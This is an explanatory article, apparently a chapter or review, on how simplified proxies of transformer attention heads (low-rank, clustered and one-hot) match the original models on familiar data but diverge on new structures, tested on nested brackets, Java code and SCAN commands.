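*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examines the mistakes of classifiers that recognise sprays of particles produced by top quarks. The teacher misclassified about half of the top-quark sprays on which it was least confident. A student trained without the teacher did better on them, while a student trained to imitate the teacher was drawn towards its mistakes. Copying these mistakes is a flaw in a student meant for use in a detector, but a stand-in meant to explain the teacher should reproduce them. Friedman and colleagues report in an appendix that agreement between the proxy and the original was lower when the original was wrong than when it was right.

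### How familiar is the "in-distribution" set?

Friedman and colleagues use the seen-structure set as their in-distribution test, although it does not look much like the training data. Its longest string has 30 tokens (28 brackets plus the start and end tokens), while training strings can have up to 512.

This is because the generator chooses each step below the maximum depth by a fair coin toss, so each additional pair of brackets makes any particular structure four times less likely. A structure with ten more pairs than another is about a million times rarer. A training set of 200,000 strings can cover the short structures but only a tiny fraction of the long ones, so a new string that repeats a training structure is almost certain to be short.

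In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues also test on fresh strings from the training distribution, rejecting only those that appeared in the training set. Almost all of these strings had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. The long unseen set, which the paper treats as a test of generalization, therefore behaves like an ordinary held-out sample.

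So part of the measured gap comes from length and the rarity of individual structures, not from a shift away from the training distribution. The proxy already diverges from the original on typical data of the kind used to fit it, so a researcher who had tested it on a random held-out sample would have noticed the problem. The finding is still a warning about testing on short, simple examples, which researchers often prefer because they are easy to inspect. To separate novelty from length, one could take long strings from the training set and redraw only their bracket types, which would keep both the structure and the length familiar.

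Whether a string is new also depends on how we describe it. Hewitt and colleagues looked at the sequence of brackets that are open at a given point, which is what a model has to remember. Dyck-(20, 10) has about 11 trillion such sequences. The training set has at most 102 million tokens, so it contains fewer than one in 100,000 of them. A string with a familiar structure can therefore still require the model to remember a combination of brackets that was not in the training set.

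Data can also be new to the proxy but not to the model. Sharma and colleagues used probes, simple models that read a quantity such as depth from a network's activations. They fitted the probes on strings with a maximum depth of 4 and tested them on strings that reached at least 8. The transformers had apparently trained on depths up to 10, so the test depths were new only to the probes. A failure in such a test reflects the probe's fit and doesn't show what the network does at depths absent from its training data.

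Friedman and colleagues' depth set contains nesting that is new to both the original and the proxy, because no string in Dyck-(20, 10) has more than ten brackets open at once. Whenever a training string reaches depth 10, the next token closes a bracket, and the deeper test strings break that rule. But a string that reaches depth 12 also contains brackets at depths 1 to 10, so an average over the whole set mixes familiar depths with unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues therefore also break down their results by the depth at which the model makes each prediction.

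## What happened when the proxies were tested on nested brackets?

Friedman and colleagues trained their bracket model from three different random starts, then ran the models and their proxies on the four test sets. The low-rank and clustered proxies failed on many new structures that the original models handled. The one-hot proxy matched the originals on new structures but slightly outperformed them on deeper nesting.

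### The original models

Each model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and a width of 32, meaning that the vector at each position has 32 entries. Friedman and colleagues tried widths from 2 to 64 and chose 32 because it was the smallest that consistently gave more than 99% accuracy on new strings from the training distribution. Sharma and colleagues trained a network of almost the same design and width, with only 43,136 parameters. A network this small may have little capacity to spare, so a wider one might tolerate the same simplifications better.

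Training ran for 100,000 steps of 128 strings, so the models saw each string about 64 times. They reached perfect accuracy on seen structures early, and near-perfect accuracy on unseen structures only later. Murty and colleagues had found the same delay in larger transformers and called it "structural grokking". During this delay, a network still makes mistakes on unseen structures, but comparing it with the final network on seen structures would show no difference between them.

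On the depth set, the final models are about 75% accurate, far above the 5% expected from random guessing, so much but not all of their ability carries over to nesting depths absent from their training data. Other transformers also get worse gradually with depth. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reports that the accuracy of a two-layer network trained on strings with two types of bracket fell from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20.

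### A hand-written algorithm for the task

An explanation of these models is easier to judge if we know one way a transformer could do the task. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proves that two layers are enough for any number of bracket types and any fixed maximum depth. The proof constructs a network whose first layer computes the depth at every position and whose second layer uses those depths to find the bracket that has to be closed next.

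After the network has read the first five brackets of the string `()[{}]`, the only bracket still open is the square one, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

The first attention head averages all positions so far equally, counting each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1. Its output at position $i$ is therefore the nesting depth divided by $i$. For example, a depth of 1 at position 5 gives 1/5.

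The second layer cannot use this number directly. Positions 1, 3 and 5 all have depth 1, but their averages are 1, 1/3 and 1/5. Even the depth itself would be unsuitable as a one-entry query or key, because a query of 1 has a larger product with a key of 2 than with a key of 1. The first MLP, with the help of a rescaling step, therefore turns the average into a vector of length one whose angle represents the depth $d$:

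$$\mathbf{d} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad \theta(d) = \arctan\left(\frac{d}{m + 2 - d}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the maximum depth. For $m = 10$, depths 0, 1 and 2 correspond to angles of 0°, 5.2° and 11.3°. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the depths are equal and smaller otherwise.

The second attention head then computes this score for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ in a string of length $n$:

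$$s_{ij} = 20m^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. With $m = 10$ the first term is multiplied by 2,000, so any difference in depth outweighs everything else. Among positions of equal depth, the second term favours opening brackets, and the third favours later positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
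| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `[` | `{` | `}` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the first head | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Angle after the first MLP | 5.2° | 0° | 5.2° | 11.3° | 5.2° |
| Score for the query at position 5 | 2002.17 | 1992.12 | 2002.50 | 1991.28 | 2000.83 |

Position 3 has the highest score. The head passes on what is stored there, and the second MLP concludes that the next bracket may be `]`. (It may also be any opening bracket, as long as the depth is below the maximum.)

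The winning score is only 0.33 above the score of the round bracket at position 1, which was closed much earlier. An ordinary attention head would give the two positions 52% and 38% of its attention, so its output would blend two bracket types. Yao and colleagues avoid this by making their second head one-hot, so all its attention goes to the highest-scoring position. A trained model with ordinary attention has to push the scores further apart.

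### How closely the trained models follow it

Friedman and colleagues plotted the activations of a trained model and found most of the features of the hand-written version. The first head attends broadly, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets lie on opposite sides of the plot. The second head attends most to the latest unmatched opening bracket. The angle of its queries and keys represents depth, as in the hand-written version.

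The model also differs from the hand-written algorithm. Its first head gives extra attention to the start token instead of weighting all positions equally. That head's value vectors encode each bracket's position and type, although counting depth requires only knowing whether a bracket opens or closes. The second head's queries and keys separate odd depths from even ones, which the hand-written algorithm does not require. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model might be using another algorithm, perhaps in addition to this one.

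Their caution is reasonable, since transformers can predict brackets without focusing attention on the matching one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer network can generate strings of any length correctly even if its second head attends equally to every position. For this to work, each closing bracket must cancel the contribution of its matching opening bracket. In `()[{}`, the round and curly pairs cancel, so only the square bracket's contribution remains for the MLP to use.

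Wen and colleagues also found that such solutions are common in practice. They trained two-layer, one-head networks on strings with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to the latest unmatched opening bracket. The attention patterns of networks with different random starts differed almost as much as random patterns do, with an average squared distance of 2.20 compared with 2.85 for random ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly found that a network without a start token was close to perfect on strings of the training length, although its attention almost never fitted the rule.

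For Dyck-(20, 10), newer experiments support Friedman and colleagues' reading. In Sharma and colleagues' models with 64 entries per vector, the second head gives between 98% and 99.7% of its attention to the latest unmatched opening bracket. They also trained models on harder versions of the language, with up to 40 types of bracket and depths of up to 18. Blocking the second head's attention to the latest unmatched opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4. One of their networks did the matching in its first layer instead, so even here training doesn't always lead to the same solution.

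### Low-rank and clustered proxies underestimate the model

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second attention head. When they reduced its queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model still matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on seen structures. By the usual standards of interpretability, this is an excellent result. A researcher who tested only seen structures would conclude that the head uses four directions and that the other 28 hardly matter.

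On unseen structures, the low-rank proxy differed considerably from the original model, and so did the clustered proxy. Both proxies' predictions and attention patterns were less faithful on new structures and at greater depths. Friedman and colleagues plot these gaps but do not state their size in the text. The original models are almost perfect on unseen structures, so nearly every disagreement there is an error by the proxy. Someone using the proxy to predict how the model handles new structures would therefore expect many errors that the model does not make.

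The shorter unseen structures are the most informative case. These strings have at most 32 tokens and stay within the training depth, so only their arrangement of opening and closing brackets is new. The discarded directions must therefore matter even at depths that were well represented in the sample used to build the proxy.

Sharma and colleagues identified directions from which a probe can read structural information, then removed them from the second head's queries and keys. The share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed eight dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Keeping only those directions also damaged the attention, so the head also depends on information outside them. Because the directions came from probes and not from an SVD, the result doesn't show what Friedman and colleagues' proxies were missing, but it suggests that a short list of readable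 directions doesn't fully describe such a head.

### Where the wrong attention lands

The proxies' attention errors follow a pattern. On the shorter unseen structures, Friedman and colleagues compared the position that received the most attention in the original with the one that received the most in the proxy. When the two differed, they were usually an even number of positions apart, and the proxy's was usually earlier.

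This pattern comes from the direction in the queries and keys that separates odd depths from even ones. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so two positions an even distance apart have depths that are both odd or both even. Their coordinates along this direction have the same sign, so the product of the coordinates is positive and raises the score. At odd distances the signs differ, and the product lowers the score. A proxy that keeps this direction will rarely confuse depth 5 with depth 4 or 6, but it can confuse depth 5 with depth 3 or 7 because it has lost some of the finer information that distinguishes them. The clustered proxy has the same weakness because some of its clusters mix depths two levels apart.

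According to Friedman and colleagues, the proxies "oversimplify" the model. They preserve the coarse rule about odd and even positions but capture depth less precisely than the model does. Errors in depth matter in this language because an opening bracket at the wrong position has the right type only one time in 20.

The original model also makes mistakes of this kind on the depth set. Friedman and colleagues examined the incorrect predictions of the original and of an eight-dimensional low-rank proxy, checking the depth of the token that received the most attention. At shallower depths, the two made similar errors, attending to a token two levels too deep or too shallow. So the proxy explains something about the original, including some of its failures.

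The error patterns diverged beyond depth 10, the deepest nesting in the training data. The difference was clearest at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded and the eight-dimensional proxy did poorly. A researcher relying on the proxy would have underestimated the depth of nesting the original could handle.

Friedman and colleagues repeated this analysis on a model with a different random start and found a similar pattern, again with more divergence at greater depths. In that model, when the query was deeper than 15, the proxy was more likely than the original to attend to tokens four levels too shallow, which is again an even number of levels but a larger error. These are only two models, with the same design and training data, so proxies of other models may well fail at different depths.

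### The one-hot proxy overestimates it

Earlier work gives good grounds for the one-hot proxy. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, called the attention in their network's second layer "virtually hard". In Friedman and colleagues' models, replacing the second head's attention with one-hot attention had little effect on seen structures or on unseen structures of either length.

On the depth set, the proxy was no longer faithful. Its accuracy was slightly higher than the original's, particularly at greater depths and in cases where the original gave the most attention to the correct bracket. In those cases, the original also gave some attention to other positions, which was sometimes enough to change its prediction. The one-hot proxy discards that extra attention and so removes the error.

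Small amounts of attention to other positions can add up. Suppose the correct bracket's score is 6 higher than every other score. With 20 other positions, the correct one gets 95% of the attention, but with 400 others it gets only 50%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes this dilution as a general weakness of ordinary attention on larger inputs, and both that paper and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) point out that attention to a single position avoids it.

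Strings in the depth set are usually long, so dilution probably plays a part, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, because the original models are almost perfect on long strings with familiar depths. In Friedman and colleagues' plots, the queries and keys for the new depths are also closer together than those for the old ones, which would reduce the correct bracket's lead and make dilution more harmful. Yao and colleagues had expected something like this, arguing that a mapping from depth to angle is hard to learn and to extend to unlimited depth. That would explain why the attention pattern becomes less regular in deeper strings.

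The one-hot proxy attends only to the position that the original model scores highest. It therefore repeats the original's errors when the wrong position scores highest, and can misrepresent the original only when the original spreads its attention over several positions. An auditor who relied on the proxy would correctly identify which bracket the model ranks first at depth 15, but would be too confident that the model then predicts the matching type.

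### Why the direction of the error matters

In the bracket experiment, the low-rank and clustered proxies underestimate how well the model generalizes, and the one-hot proxy overestimates it, even though all three simplify the same head and match it closely on familiar structures. Researchers therefore can't treat a proxy's performance as a lower limit on the model's.

Overestimating a model's ability is worse if people depend on the model to work, but underestimating it is worse if the ability is dangerous. An auditor might then conclude from the proxy that the model cannot do something it can. In this experiment, the overestimate was slight, while the low-rank proxy underestimated the model considerably on unseen structures.

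A verbal explanation can mislead in the same way. "The second head attends to the latest unmatched opening bracket" describes the models well on familiar data. Taken literally, it implies perfect accuracy at every depth, because it includes no limit. It overestimates the original's accuracy even more than the one-hot proxy does, since the proxy inherits the original's mistakes about which bracket should get the most attention.

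Success on one kind of new data also doesn't guarantee success on another. The one-hot proxy remained faithful on unseen structures, both short and long, and failed only when the nesting became deeper. A researcher who had stopped testing before that point could reasonably have reported that the proxy had passed an out-of-distribution test.

Friedman and colleagues relate these results to the classical idea in statistics that simpler models generalize better. The low-rank and clustered proxies go against this idea, since they are simpler than the original and generalize worse. The one-hot proxy fits it, but has a particular advantage on this task because the correct rule for closing a bracket depends on a single earlier position.

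## Does the same gap appear in computer code and command sequences?

The bracket language has no words or names, so results from it might not apply to richer data. Friedman and colleagues also tested proxies on computer code and on a set of artificial commands. They found a gap on some kinds of new data but not on others.

### From Java to other languages

The code comes from a collection that *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019) introduced for research on code search. It contains about 6 million functions (short, named pieces of a program) in six programming languages. Friedman and colleagues trained their models on about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The models have four layers with four attention heads each. They predict one character at a time, so they can also process other languages that use the same characters.

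The new data were more deeply nested Java functions and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. These three languages share some of Java's punctuation, such as curly brackets around blocks of code, so a model trained on Java should do fairly well on parts of them. The researchers simplified one head at a time and left the other fifteen unchanged. For the main results, they scored only the cases that the original model predicted correctly.

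Agreement was lower on the unseen languages than on Java, and in a paired t-test the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.005 or less. The appendix pairs the scores by the model's random start, which gives three pairs. With so few, a two-sided test gives a value this low only if the average difference is at least eight times the standard deviation of the differences. The gap must therefore have been about the same size in all three models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training, although all three had the same design and training data.

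On deeper Java there was no discernible gap. This is surprising after the bracket experiment, but depth matters much less in Java. Consider the body of a function that adds up prices:

```java
{ for (Item x : items) { sum += price(x.tags[0]); } }
```

If all types of bracket count, the square brackets are at depth four, so this function would be too deep for the training set. But almost every character in it is at a familiar depth, so a failure at the deepest point would barely change an average over all characters. Nearby text also helps predict the type of a closing bracket. A semicolon at the end of a line suggests that the next closing bracket will be curly, whereas in the bracket language only the matching opening bracket reveals the type. So the null result may show only that few predictions in Java depend on precise depth.

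### Repeated words and induction heads

The gap also depended on the kind of character. It was largest for closing brackets and for repeated words, meaning words that had already occurred in the function, such as a variable's name. It was smaller for whitespace and for keywords, the fixed vocabulary of a programming language. A model can often guess a space or the end of `return` from the last few characters. It usually needs information from one particular place further back to complete a variable's name or close a bracket, so an error in attention harms those predictions more.

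Induction heads, which section 1 described for the sequence A B C A B, are the best-known mechanism for repeating earlier text. Here is how one could help a character-level model:

```java
int count = 0;
return cou
```

The next character should be `n`. An induction head at the final `u` has to attend to the `n` in `count`, because that `n` follows an earlier `u`. But the earlier `u` in `return` is followed by `r`, so a head that matched only one character would divide its attention between `n` and `r`. To attend to the correct one, it has to match at least the two characters `ou`, so its queries and keys need to carry information about several preceding characters. A proxy with few directions or clusters will probably fail to distinguish some of the many such combinations.

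The mechanism needs two layers because a token shares no information with the token that followed its earlier copy until a previous-token head supplies some (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small networks to copy repeated segments of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested them on segments of 25 tokens with different token frequencies. A two-layer network abruptly learned to copy both kinds of segment after about 2,000 training steps, but a one-layer network never did. The training data also had to be varied. With fewer than about 740 different segments, two-layer networks failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, although they could memorise the segments if there were few enough.

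By definition, induction heads work on new material. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies them by running a model on a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence. The model can't have memorised the sequence, so a head that raises the probability of the correct token must be using the earlier copy.

In Friedman and colleagues' code model, simplifying a single head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages, a faithfulness gap of up to 14 percentage points. The proxy's flaws are easier to notice here than in the bracket case, where the low-rank proxy looked almost perfect on familiar structures. This proxy already changes a quarter of the correct predictions on Java, so checking repeated words separately would show that it is poor. An average over all characters would partly hide the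 problem because it includes many easy predictions.

### What larger models add

These code models are tiny by current standards, and simplifying one head out of sixteen is a small change. In the bracket model, the simplified head was the only one in its layer, so no other head there could compensate. Larger models have more redundant heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary language models on sequences of 128 tokens. Simplifying one of these might change very little, even if that head lost much of its function. A complete explanation would have to simplify all of them, and the errors could then add up.

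The heads may also differ in what they copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. A proxy with damaged token-level heads could therefore do well on ordinary prose, where a paraphrase makes sense, but fail on arbitrary names.

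Song and colleagues found something similar when they removed 50 induction heads from several language models, most with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The models still did well on ordinary prompts, such as ones for sorting objects into the categories "sport", "plant" and "animal". When arbitrary symbols replaced the category names, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. The researchers suggest that models can rely on memorised facts for ordinary prompts but need the induction heads to work out what a new symbol means. If we treat the reduced model as a proxy for the original, it is faithful only on familiar prompts.

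The pattern is less regular on mathematical word problems. Removing 150 induction heads from Llama3-70B lowered its accuracy from 89% to 86% on ordinary problems, and from 96% to 61% on versions with symbols in place of names. But in the older Llama2-70B, the same intervention lowered accuracy sharply on both, from 59% to 21% on ordinary problems and from 87% to 51% on the versions with symbols.

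Removing heads is cruder than reducing their dimensions. Engineers who compress the stored keys of large models to save memory use a method closer to the low-rank proxy, and their experiments also address a weakness in the Java comparison. Agreement might be lower on PHP because the kept directions suit Java, or because any 16 directions would do worse on PHP. Distinguishing these explanations requires fitting the directions again on the new data.

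Zhang (2026), in *SAKI-RoPE*, used principal component analysis to compress each key in Llama 3.1-8B from 128 dimensions to 32, then measured how many of the 64 most-attended positions the compressed keys still identified. With directions fitted on literature, the median head identified 74.8% of these positions on literature and 61.7% on computer code. With directions fitted on code, it identified 74.4% on code. Code was therefore about as easy to compress as literature, and nearly all of the drop from literature to code came from using directions fitted on a different kind of text.

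This confirms that low-rank simplifications of a modern model's attention depend on the data used to fit them. It doesn't show how much the model's predictions would change, since attention can often move between positions without affecting the answer. Other compression experiments suggest that the effect on whole tasks is often modest. *RACE* (2026) reports differences of less than 6% on most tasks when the fitting data change. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model with 12 billion parameters could still retrieve information from a long text when the compression was fitted on code, though comments in ordinary language in the code files may have helped. Both papers measure task performance, which is only indirect evidence about faithfulness because a compressed model can keep its score while giving different answers from the original.

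### Commands and actions

Friedman and colleagues' other test uses SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed to study systematic generalization. A model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

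In the "add jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, while the other verbs also occur in longer commands. The test set consists of the longer commands with "jump". In the length split, training commands require at most 22 actions and test commands require 24 to 48. The best of Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks averaged only 1.2% accuracy on "add jump" and 20.8% on length.

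On the "add jump" split, Friedman and colleagues' original models were about 99% accurate, and their proxies showed no gap. On the length split, the original models were about 60% accurate, and the proxies showed a small but consistent gap.

The original model succeeded on "add jump" with a training set that included many extra verbs, a method from Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022). In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, they added invented commands with verbs such as "swim" and "clap", but still showed "jump" only once and on its own. Standard transformers then generalized almost perfectly. As the number of verbs grew, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, so the model was more likely to treat it like them.

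Another experiment by Patel and colleagues supports this account. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs, froze its internal layers, and continued training on the original SCAN data, so that only the embeddings and output layer could change. The model generalized almost perfectly, but it generalized very poorly when they let all the weights change. The frozen layers already contained the rules for "twice" and "opposite left", so the model only needed to learn an embedding for "jump" that let those rules apply to it.

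This probably protects the proxies as well. In the first layer, the queries for "jump" and "walk" at the same position differ by

$$q_{\text{jump}} - q_{\text{walk}} = W_Q\,(x_{\text{jump}} - x_{\text{walk}}),$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the head and $W_Q$ is its query matrix. (This ignores the rescaling of vectors between steps.) If the two vectors are close together, so are the queries, and the same holds for the keys. Directions or clusters that work for "walk twice" should then also work for "jump twice". The model still has to tell the verbs apart in order to output JUMP instead of WALK, but it can do that with the values, which the proxies leave unchanged.

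In Lake and Baroni's network, by contrast, "jump" was not close to any of the training commands. Its nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity of only 0.15, compared with 0.73 between "run" and its nearest neighbour, "look". That network could carry out hardly any of the new commands, so there were almost no correct outputs for a proxy to get wrong. The extra verbs made the original model succeed, but they also made its attention heads respond to "jump" much as they did to familiar words. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that a proxy would match the original on new words that the model handles in some other way.

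Longer sequences are different because they require the model to use output positions it never reached in training, such as that of the thirtieth action. The model's queries and keys at those positions may differ from any in the sample used to fit the proxy, which could explain the small gap on the length split.

### When to expect a gap

How new an input looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a proxy will diverge from the original model. The model had never received the command "jump twice", and a Java function with four levels of brackets exceeds an explicit limit of the training set, but neither produced a measurable gap. The low-rank and clustered proxies did fail on the short unseen bracket structures, which look much less unusual.

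The results fit a narrower expectation that a gap is likely when the new data give the simplified head queries and keys unlike those in the fitting sample, and the prediction depends on finding one position among several similar ones. Variable names in an unfamiliar programming language plausibly meet both conditions. The word "jump" probably doesn't meet the first, and most characters in deeply nested Java don't meet the second.

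This hypothesis comes from a handful of small models, and none of these experiments varied the two conditions separately. Code would be a good place to vary them separately. One could give the variables in ordinary Java functions new names made of unusual character combinations, without changing the grammar or nesting, and compare agreement on the renamed variables with agreement on the whitespace around them.

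## Why can a proxy match on familiar data and fail on new data?

An attention head favours positions with higher scores. A proxy can get every score slightly wrong and still favour the same position as the original, as long as its errors are small compared with the differences between scores. On new data, those differences may shrink or the errors may grow, and the proxy may then favour a different position.

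### Leads and errors

The low-rank proxy leaves out part of each attention score, namely the dot product of the dropped parts of the query and key. Its error on key $j$ is therefore

$$e_j = q_\perp \cdot k_{j\perp}$$

where $\perp$ marks the dropped parts. Let $s_j$ be the original score and $\tilde s_j = s_j - e_j$ the proxy's. If position 1 has the highest score in the original, its lead over a rival $j$ in the proxy is

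$$\tilde s_1 - \tilde s_j = (s_1 - s_j) - (e_1 - e_j)$$

If every error is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the last bracket is at most $2\varepsilon$. So whenever the original lead is more than $2\varepsilon$, the proxy ranks the same key first. With a smaller lead it may still do so, because the errors on two keys can cancel. The same argument applies to the clustered proxy, whose errors come from the distance between each vector and its cluster centre.

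A small example shows how a proxy can diverge from the original. The query is (3, 0.5), and the proxy keeps only the first coordinate, which holds about 97% of the query's squared length (9 out of 9.25).

| Key | Full score | Score from the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Right key (2.9, 0.5) | 8.95 | 8.70 |
| Familiar rival (−3, 0.5) | −8.75 | −9.00 |
| New rival (3, −0.5) | 8.75 | 9.00 |

Against the familiar rival, the right key leads by 17.7, and the two errors cancel exactly. A researcher could test the proxy on a million rivals of this kind without finding a fault. Against the new rival, the right key leads by only 0.2, which is less than $2\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the proxy ranks the rival first even though the errors are no larger than before.

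A proxy can also fail because the parts it drops grow larger. With a query of (3, 2), the original model scores the right key, (2, 2), at 10 and a rival key, (3, 0), at 9. A proxy that uses only the first coordinate scores them at 6 and 9, so it picks the rival. This happens even though the right key's lead in the original model is 1, five times the lead in the table.

A proxy is more likely to fail on longer inputs, even if nothing else changes, because the right key must score higher than every other key and a longer string contains more keys. This probably explains part of the difference between the bracket proxies' results on short and long strings. It is less likely to explain their failures on short strings with unseen structures, which suggest that other keys score closer to the right one or that the proxies' errors are larger.

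The condition concerns only which key ranks first. The attention weights change too, by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$ in either direction. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is about 10%, but for $\varepsilon = 1$ a weight could become about seven times as large.

### Did the fitting data lack the needed directions?

In the table, the right key and the familiar rival have the same second coordinate, so a researcher who sampled only such keys would not see that this coordinate can distinguish keys. On this explanation, the proxy fails because the new data vary along directions in which the sample hardly varied.

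Zhang's compression experiment fits this well, because fitting the directions again on computer code removed nearly all of the drop from literature to code.

Missing directions explain the bracket results less well. Friedman and colleagues fitted their proxies to training sequences, but the proxies were about as unfaithful on fresh strings from the training distribution as on long unseen structures. Strings from the same distribution as the fitting sample should not depend on directions that the sample lacked. The sample is also unlikely to have missed directions by chance, because its 1,000 sequences supply thousands of vectors and the head has only 32 dimensions. Missing directions may still contribute to the mismatch on the depth set, since no training string reaches depth 11.

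A proxy that replaces several parts of a network can itself create unfamiliar data. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) replaced transformer layers with linear maps. Replacing only the last layer of the language model Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 1.71. (A perplexity of 47 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 47 equally likely tokens.) Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151. Errors accumulated in the residual stream, and each replacement changed the inputs to later layers, which made linear maps fit those layers less well. Friedman and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they simplified one head at a time, but a complete explanation of a network could not avoid it.

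### Features that are present but weak

Even if the sample contains the needed directions, researchers may discard them because the vectors vary only slightly along them. Lampinen, who co-wrote the bracket study, has examined this possibility with other colleagues.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network without attention to report two features of lists of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for lists outside its training set. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*.

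The researchers then kept only the top principal components of that layer. Two were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one. They suggest that something similar may have happened in the bracket models, if the harder test sets depend on more complex features.

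A network can rely on a feature with so little variance because later weights can amplify it. Suppose one coordinate is always 3 or −3 and the output multiplies it by 1, while another is 0.3 or −0.3 and the output multiplies it by 10. Both contribute 3 or −3 to the output, but the first has 99% of the variance. The bit-list network showed a sign of this amplification, because reversing its answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to its activations than reversing its answer about the easy one.

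Salfati puts this as a formula, in which the importance of a direction is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it. Principal component analysis measures only the first factor. In GPT-2, Salfati projected the residual stream onto its top directions in several of the middle layers:

| Directions kept (of 768) | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
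| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

GPT-2 is an extreme case, since two directions hold 90% of the variance after one of these layers. The formula is also only a rough guide. Salfati found roughly equal sensitivity in all directions, in which case the formula would rank them by variance again. Adding a little noise along a direction may also be a poor test of what happens when the direction is removed. Still, the table is a reason to doubt that "95% of variance explained" shows a proxy is good.

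Researchers can instead choose directions by their effect on the output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. The chosen directions captured a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance in vectors that represent concepts, but that component affected the tested task more than the rest did.

Lampinen and colleagues point out in their later paper that ignoring variance altogether would not help. The bit-list network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last internal layer must be irrelevant to them, and a method that treated all dimensions equally would mostly describe noise. Interventions alone do not solve the problem either. Researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with a method such as principal component analysis, so they can confirm that those features matter but not learn what they have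 missed.

Learning order, complexity and frequency affect how strongly a network represents a feature, apart from how much the task needs it. In the 2024 experiments, features that the network learned earlier took up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the difference between it and the easy feature but did not remove it. The remaining difference seems to arise because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its four bits, the difference disappeared. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

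The bracket models mastered seen structures early in training and unseen ones only later, so the effect of learning order may mean that whatever they learned later is weakly represented. This is a guess, and the bias towards simple features is not universal. Some image classifiers in the same study represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. In transformers trained to classify strings of brackets, maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at one stage of the network, and the type of the first bracket, a much simpler feature, explained the most at another.

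A weakly represented feature produces a faithfulness gap only if it matters more often on the new data. If a dropped direction mattered equally on all inputs, the proxy would be equally poor on all of them, and any test would show it. In the example with three keys, the strong first coordinate is enough to tell the correct key from the familiar rival, and the weak one matters only when the first coordinates nearly tie. The bracket proxies fail in the same way. They preserve whether a depth is odd or even and roughly how large it is, which is enough unless a string contains a rival two levels away. If this explanation is right, proxies should also fail on familiar data in cases where the strong features barely distinguish two positions.

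### What compression damages first

Engineers who compress networks face the same problem, because average accuracy can hide worse performance on some inputs. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) examines pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network. Pruning could remove many of an image classifier's weights with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but the images it affected most were harder than usual for both networks and people to classify. Friedman and colleagues note the parallel with their own results. Perhaps difficult inputs are fragile, and almost any simplification would affect them first.

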